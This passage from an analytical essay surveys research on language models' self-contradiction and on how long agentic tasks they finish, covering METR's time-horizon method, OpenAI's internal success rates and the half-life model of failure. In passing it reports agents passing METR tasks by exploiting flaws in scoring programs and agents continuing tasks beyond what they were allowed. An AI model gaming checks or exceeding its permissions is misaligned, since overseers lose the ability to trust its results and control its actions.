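Andrews and Sarkar give the clearest measurement for recent frontier models. They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked it, in separate sessions, for the chance that the next day's return would fall within various overlapping ranges.

In one set of answers, the model put the chance of a small fall at 40% and the chance of a small rise at 38.33%. The chance of one or the other should then have been 78.33%, but the model put it at 81.67%. A bettor could use the difference to make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar.

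Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model in the test, is an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It is older and less capable than the newest frontier models, which is evidence that models don't automatically become more coherent as they become more capable. But the researchers used each company's default reasoning settings, so some models may have had less chance to think before answering. The test also covers only one kind of question.

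GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers 95% of the time when the researchers repeated a question five times, so its errors were mostly not random, and averaging the answers helped only slightly. But irrelevant remarks, such as the user mentioning that their phone battery was at 70%, made it much less coherent, in the worst cases by a factor of about ten.

Questions that tied two stocks together also made the model less coherent. They added about 0.24 cents per dollar to the guaranteed profit, which is more than the average profit on the simpler questions. This fits the idea that contradictions are more common in closely connected material. When the model saw all 14 questions about one stock together, the contradictions almost disappeared. So it could give coherent answers, but usually didn't when it couldn't see the related questions.

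At least one frontier model does very well on simple negation. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%. A model can pass that test and still fail others, as the stock questions show.

Models can also contradict themselves when they grade their own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack. A model might have to give an example of a concept and later judge whether the example is valid. In one case, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then said that the line lacked some of them. Scores run from 0, for agreement no better than chance, to 1, for perfect agreement.

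The ten models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in that order in 2025. On the six tests about examples and attributes, their average scores were 0.83, 0.88 and 0.78. The scores did not improve steadily, though the differences are small and the period is short. In a harder test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is not clearly better than chance. In some of those failures, the model may have rewritten the question badly and then answered its faulty version correctly.

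Only one of these studies plots a trend across many models over time, and it measures stability rather than contradiction. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added irrelevant sentences to questions and checked whether models still gave the same answers. For example, they might put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Across 26 models, later releases tended to be more stable. They tested all 26 on only one subject, high-school statistics, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

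Together, these results make it likely that the best current models contradict themselves less on simple, self-contained questions than most models did in 2023. They do not establish a general decline. A test of that would need to give several generations of frontier models the same fresh questions, including some that depend on each other, with the same amount of written reasoning.

### Consistent but wrong

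A model can avoid every contradiction and still be wrong, for example by placing both Australia's capital and its parliament in Sydney. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, so no bettor could guarantee a profit against the forecaster, even though almost any bet would win.

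Real models can also be consistently wrong, and testing for consistency would not reveal these errors. Wu and colleagues found questions to which models gave the same wrong answer whatever irrelevant context the researchers added. A noticeable cluster of these questions was in high-school statistics, perhaps because the models had learned the same misconceptions.

Contradictions set a minimum number of errors. If a model answers "no" to both "Is this X?" and "Is this not X?", exactly one of the answers is wrong. Li and colleagues asked 480 such pairs of questions. If any probability above 50% counts as a yes, Qwen3.8-27B's first-word answers contradicted each other in 200 pairs, so at least 200 of its 960 answers (21%) were wrong. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, contradicted itself in 32 pairs, for a minimum error rate of about 3%.

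But Jev had a much smaller advantage in choosing the right category. It gave the correct category the highest probability for 63.8% of the texts, compared with 56.3% for Qwen, even though it had less than a sixth as many contradictions. A falling contradiction rate therefore shows that a model's answers are more consistent and include fewer of the errors that contradictions guarantee, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining answers are true.

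Consistency and accuracy often improve together. Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models ranked nearly the same on coherence as on accuracy. This is probably because more capable models are better at both, so training a model only to agree with itself would not necessarily make it more accurate.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found the opposite relationship in medicine. They checked how often each of the ten models repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in AI answers about patients. Models that agreed more with their own grading repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. A model that scored 0.1 higher for agreement had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

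This result is less alarming than it sounds because it comes from only ten models, and within a single model, greater agreement about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Much of the association also depended on one test, in which the model had to write an incomplete justification for a correct answer and then judge it. Medical advice often has a similar flaw, when it is broadly correct but doesn't warn the patient when to seek urgent help.

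Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. This matters for the argument that models can make up for their mistakes by checking their work, because a model that readily approves whatever it has written will do well on many tests of self-agreement but rarely catch its own errors.

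## How long a task agents can finish, on tests and at work

Researchers can track agency across generations of models better than they can track consistency, because METR has run the same kind of test on models released since 2019. By that test, the tasks agents can finish are now getting about ten times longer each year. OpenAI's and Google's records of work inside their own companies suggest that the tasks agents can finish are much shorter, and people disagree about which evidence is the better guide to agency.

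### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task must also be a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault, so the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

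METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

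For each new model, METR first tests scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR searches the runs for signs of cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

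p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)ˢ equals one quarter, because 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's original 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the curve, with *s* at about 0.58, so the model's other horizons can be calculated from them.

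| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at five hours. The curve predicts that the model will fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and finish about a fifth of week-long ones, although METR had very few long tasks to test the second prediction on.

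A success rate of 50% could mean that an agent always finishes half the tasks and never the others, or that it finishes every task half the time. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5's runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend since 2019

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, it enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and compared the growth rates under the two versions.

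| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row is the same in both versions partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The confidence interval for the newer rate since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

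METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, or tenfold growth in a year. METR had found a shorter doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, but the set of tasks has changed, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown.

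The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show its upper limit. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

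Harder tasks help with that problem, but it is expensive to pay several experts to spend a week on each one. In the 228-task version, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Most of the human times in the November version are also estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. If every human time is too high by the same factor, every model's horizon is too high by that factor, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

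An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated how long the long tasks take an average professional, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet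 in early 2025, so the graph probably overstates progress in those two years. The unevenness can't explain the growth since then, which has been in the range where difficulty rises faster with task length.

### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. This resembles part of the researchers' own job, which is to think of an ability worth measuring and a way to measure it that a clever model can't cheat. No program can check whether they have succeeded.

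METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Yet METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, it had rated models' designs "clearly below the bar". Both findings can hold if a design can clear the bar by being competent, without being useful enough for METR to pay to run it. Many people's first proposals would probably not be useful enough to run either.

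In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This tests discernment more directly than designing an evaluation does, because the model only has to tell good arguments from bad ones. The result is what we would expect if models have plenty of ideas but can't choose between them.

These are only a few tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is much harder to study and "especially to quantify". Two ratings a year apart show improvement but don't establish its rate. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

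Some open-ended work can be scored with a number. In 2026 METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what further progress cost with people and with AI models. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run.

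The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal gains. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so even the best ran out of profitable ideas fairly early. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

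The contest gives quick, checkable scores, which suit language models, yet they still fell behind people as the budget grew. Even when progress is measurable, an agent can struggle with a task if it runs out of good ideas. But the newest model compared was a generation behind GPT-6.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to publish how well its agents do on work its own researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates how often the agents finish a task without anyone intervening.

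| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which implies a doubling about every five months. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, but the result is so far below METR's figure of a working week that a better curve would be unlikely to reach it.

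Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

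Agents usually failed to write serving software, even though a program can test it for speed and errors. Communication had one of the higher rates, and no program can check whether an explanation to a colleague is clear. Whether a program can check the work therefore does not by itself explain how well agents did. One possible reason for the difference is that serving software has to fit into a large system shaped by many past decisions, whereas a colleague can use an explanation with small flaws.

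The rise since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and choose easy tasks 72% of the time, the rate rises to 46% with no change in the agents.

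The bias could also go the other way. People who trust an agent more tend to give it harder work, which lowers its success rate even as the agent improves. OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of real tasks to separate these effects.

OpenAI announced in an earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is consistent with that definition, which only requires success on some of the longer tasks. But the low rate does show how much the system's success depends on human direction.

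OpenAI's researchers put a good deal of effort into directing agents. In October, their agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once at the busiest time of day. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

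But the same staff complained that agents had worse judgment than they did about research directions and the quality of code, data and scientific writing. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Interviewees credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though some said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had contributed important ideas about the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

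In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that some agents had continued a task beyond what they were allowed to do. This suggests that such agents have more trouble judging when to stop than taking initiative.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work of developing its models in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. This percentage can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic measures a share of all the work, weighted by the time people would need to do it, while OpenAI measures the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic's estimate also relies partly on ratings by Claude.

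### Freelance jobs and household chores

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on projects that clients have paid freelancers to do, such as animation and architectural design. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

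When the index was introduced, the best agent scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

This is some of the strongest evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that can be checked automatically. A program can't check whether an animation would satisfy a client, and many of these projects take a professional days. The agent's work also has to be more than barely acceptable, because it must match a paid professional's.

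The projects are still easier to delegate than most jobs, because the client has already decided what is needed and written it down in a brief that a stranger can understand. On this evidence, Claude Fable 5.2 would probably fall short of a professional on more than half of such projects.

Personal chores often come without such a brief. Researchers built ShellBench using more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. It places agents in a simulated life with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of the relevant attempts. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least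 one safety requirement.

A person would find most of these chores easier than a week of software engineering. They are hard for agents because the agent has to notice that a calendar entry nobody mentioned affects the task. Missing this is a failure to connect facts as well as a failure of agency.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. A Meta model scored 56% in a scaffold called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but worse in Claude Code. A single score therefore may not predict how well an agent will do in a different product.

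### Whether METR's tasks resemble work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Witkin's two main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

METR itself had listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with another agent, and it rarely has to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the agent can often try again, unlike an engineer who has deleted a customer's data.

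METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole of their work instead of relying on automatic tests. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR times people who are new to the project, like freelancers or new hires, and someone who already knew the code would often need much less time.

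The measure also doesn't apply reliably to other kinds of task. In a January 2026 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. It also cited an OpenAI test built from paid software jobs, where a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly track the hours a job takes. And benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which favours tasks where rapid progress is likely.

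Witkin is right that nobody should read the graph as a forecast of job losses. His complaint about the sample is less damaging, because ErnestScribbler found that even large errors in the human times hardly change the doubling time. "Almost nothing" is also too strong now that OpenAI has published its own figures, which show that its agents have improved both on METR's tests and on real work, though the real work tasks they finish are much shorter.

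### Whether half the time is good enough

Gary Marcus's main objection is to the 50% standard. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours, and some forecasters worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had run out of difficult tasks only at the 50% success level. At 80%, the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement, and at 95% there would be even more. He considers reliability the central problem with generative AI, and a graph that requires success only half the time doesn't address it.

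He added that the graph covers only software. It doesn't show that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly. And software engineers may oversee projects for months or years, while METR's tasks at that time took a day or two at most.

METR publishes 80% horizons but says it can't measure 99% horizons well. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Small faults in the test would also matter more. If one task in 50 has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent will score only 98%, so METR could never observe 99% success. The same fault would hardly affect an estimate of the 50% horizon.

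METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. That is reasonable for tasks like METR's, but it is only a guess for 95% or 99%, and it doesn't address Marcus's practical point. An employer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it fails now and how much harm each failure would do. A 50% success rate is useful when a person can quickly spot a bad result and try again, as with a chart that won't display, but not when the agent is paying invoices.

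### How large the gap is between tests and work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, an author and investor, uses the companies' figures to estimate how much the tests exaggerate the length of tasks agents can finish. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google estimate is based on data from a single period, which the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

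Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures aren't entirely the agent's fault. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request, and sometimes the tools it depends on break. He says his overall conclusions don't depend much on the size of the adjustment.

He compared these results with projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. The projected horizons were about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which were 41 and 33 times as long as the real ones. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

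These ratios overstate the error in METR's own measurements, because the six- and nine-hour figures are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon from METR that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but the two figures are for different models.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how each side measures time. As Naam acknowledges, METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist might finish the same task in as little as a tenth of the time. If an OpenAI researcher could do in 54 minutes what takes METR's contractor nine hours, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold, and Google's to about 4.1-fold. A tenfold speed advantage is the top of the estimated range, so the true gaps are probably larger. Still, the difference in timing may explain much of the measured gaps.

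Naam's claim about growth matters more, since rapid doubling would soon make up for any fixed gap. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections, and Faisal reports that by his calculation the gap roughly tripled. The rough curve based on OpenAI's rates for the two ranges of task length gives a similar result. From March to October, its 50% horizon rises from 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, while its 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes. On this estimate, agents became able to finish much longer tasks half the time, but only slightly longer tasks 80% of the time.

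That contrast is worth taking seriously, but it is uncertain. The 80% figures depend on extrapolating to tasks of a few minutes from data on tasks of at least two hours. Ambiguous requests and broken tools would also distort these figures the most. If one request in four is impossible to carry out, even a perfect agent cannot reach 80% on tasks of any length. If researchers gave their agents harder work as the year went on, the true improvement was larger than either horizon suggests.

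## Whether inconsistency limits long tasks

An agent has far more chances to go wrong in a week-long job than in a five-minute one. If every step carries a small risk of error and any error ruins the job, agents fail at long tasks only because they are slightly unreliable at short ones. Inconsistent reasoning and limited agency would then be the same bottleneck, and making models more consistent would be enough to make them good agents.

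Most of the evidence on this concerns reliability from run to run. Contradictions between facts matter here as one cause of errors.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes *n* steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the length of task that the agent finishes at that rate:

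n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Steps the agent gets right | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Once errors are rare, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long. The same improvement would barely change the score on a test of single steps, since going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can finish.

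They also built a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and has to add up the numbers for the words the researchers name. In one version, the researchers named all the words at once and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of words and Gemini on about 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per word led to an 18-fold difference in length.

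The steps of this task are all alike, whereas real work mixes easy steps with hard ones. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long work.

### Failure as a half-life

METR's tasks aren't divided into steps, but METR records how long people take to complete them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, and its half-life would be its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

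Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. It also explained why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days, because halving the risk of failure per minute doubles every horizon. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

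### How the half-life model fits newer results

The model's prediction of 3.1 is easy to check against METR's estimates, which here come from two versions of its test.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | about 26 min | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
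| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | about 4 |

All six ratios are above 3.1, so these agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts from their 50% horizons. The individual ratios are imprecise. In the first version of METR's test, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.4 times the estimate (METR, 2026). METR later lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. The ratios also depend on how the curve is fitted. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted GPT-5's results and got a steeper curve, on which the ratio would be about 3.5.

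METR estimates both horizons from one fitted curve, so a flaw in the curve's shape could bias every ratio in the same direction. OpenAI's success rates on its own researchers' tasks don't have this problem, and they declined more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure implies. Under a constant risk, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which predicts 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI reports 35%. In March, they finished 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% for the longer ones, but OpenAI reports 13%.

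Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a number *k* for how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if it is higher. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

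The change matters most for high reliability. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute, instead of nine minutes. But the actual 99% horizon is unknown. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and makes this horizon about 20 times as long.

### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

A falling risk would mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps because they have come to understand the project. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same figures without any agent becoming more reliable. For example, if half of the three-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate are easy, with a success rate of 83%, and half are hard, with a rate of 9%, the average is 46%. If every task becomes twice as long at the same risk per hour, the rates fall to 69% and 1%, and the average falls to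 35%. These averages match OpenAI's October figures, even though each task follows the half-life model exactly.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate. They might give an agent a six-hour task only when it looks suitable, and do awkward ones themselves or split them into shorter tasks. The long tasks would then be easier per hour than the short ones, and that alone would make the success rate decline slowly with task length. Changes in these choices could also help explain why the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon on a rough curve through OpenAI's figures. The half-life model requires both to grow at the same rate.

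Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the risk of failure falls during each task. A METR curve whose 50% horizon is more than four times its 80% horizon is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

Repeated runs provide more information. If an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant, doing a one-hour task twice exposes it to as much risk as doing a two-hour task of the same kind once. The agent should therefore succeed on both runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. This holds for any mix of tasks, provided that long tasks aren't harder per minute than short ones.

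In METR's 228-task data, Zhao estimates that for a typical leading model, succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as hard as succeeding once at an 86-minute task. So a two-hour task was harder than two one-hour tasks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the risk of failure fell as a task went on. Either errors build up during a task, or longer tasks are harder for AI than their extra length suggests. We can't tell which from METR's data because no agent attempts the same task at two different lengths.

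The result also depends on which tasks are included. Of the ten leading models in that data, nine clearly departed from a constant risk of failure in the main analysis. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none did. Overall, there is only weak evidence that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, and no good evidence that they become less likely to.

### Tasks that an agent always fails

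Better reliability would help an agent that makes random slips, but not one that lacks an ability the task requires. In METR's runs, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never completed another third and varied on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six runs.

The pattern also holds for AIs other than GPT-5. Across 26 AIs in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time. If runs were independent and success depended only on the AI and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets would have had matching results. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a similar result from τ-bench, where GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If attempts were independent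 and every task had the same 61% chance of success, it would have completed only 2% of tasks on all eight.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much random variation lowers GPT-5's success rate. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, so that its overall success rate is 50%. If it could repeat its best attempt every time, it would complete all of those tasks and reach 67%, but still fail the remaining third. On this estimate, variation between runs accounts for a third of GPT-5's failures near its horizon.

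The true share may be larger, because six failures don't prove that a task is beyond the model. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing six times in a row. The share also differs between tests. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested agents that use a scientific simulation program. In one setup, the answers to 59% of the questions could change between right and wrong when the researchers reran the test. Most of this variation didn't show in the overall score, which had a standard deviation of only 5.5 points.

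A model can make the same mistake in every run because it reasons inconsistently, for example if it never connects two facts that it knows. The estimate of a third therefore caps how much GPT-5 could gain from better repeatability, but not how much it could gain from better reasoning.

### Differences between runs

Agents that behave similarly from run to run also tend to succeed more often. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) had models attempt each of ten tasks five times. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a test made from real software bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour varied by 15.2% between runs (the standard deviation as a share of the average), and it succeeded in 58% of its attempts. GPT-5's behaviour varied by 32.2%, and it succeeded in 32%.

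Ten tasks are too few to establish much, and steadier behaviour may not cause success. A model that understands a bug will probably take a similar route each time and also fix it more often.

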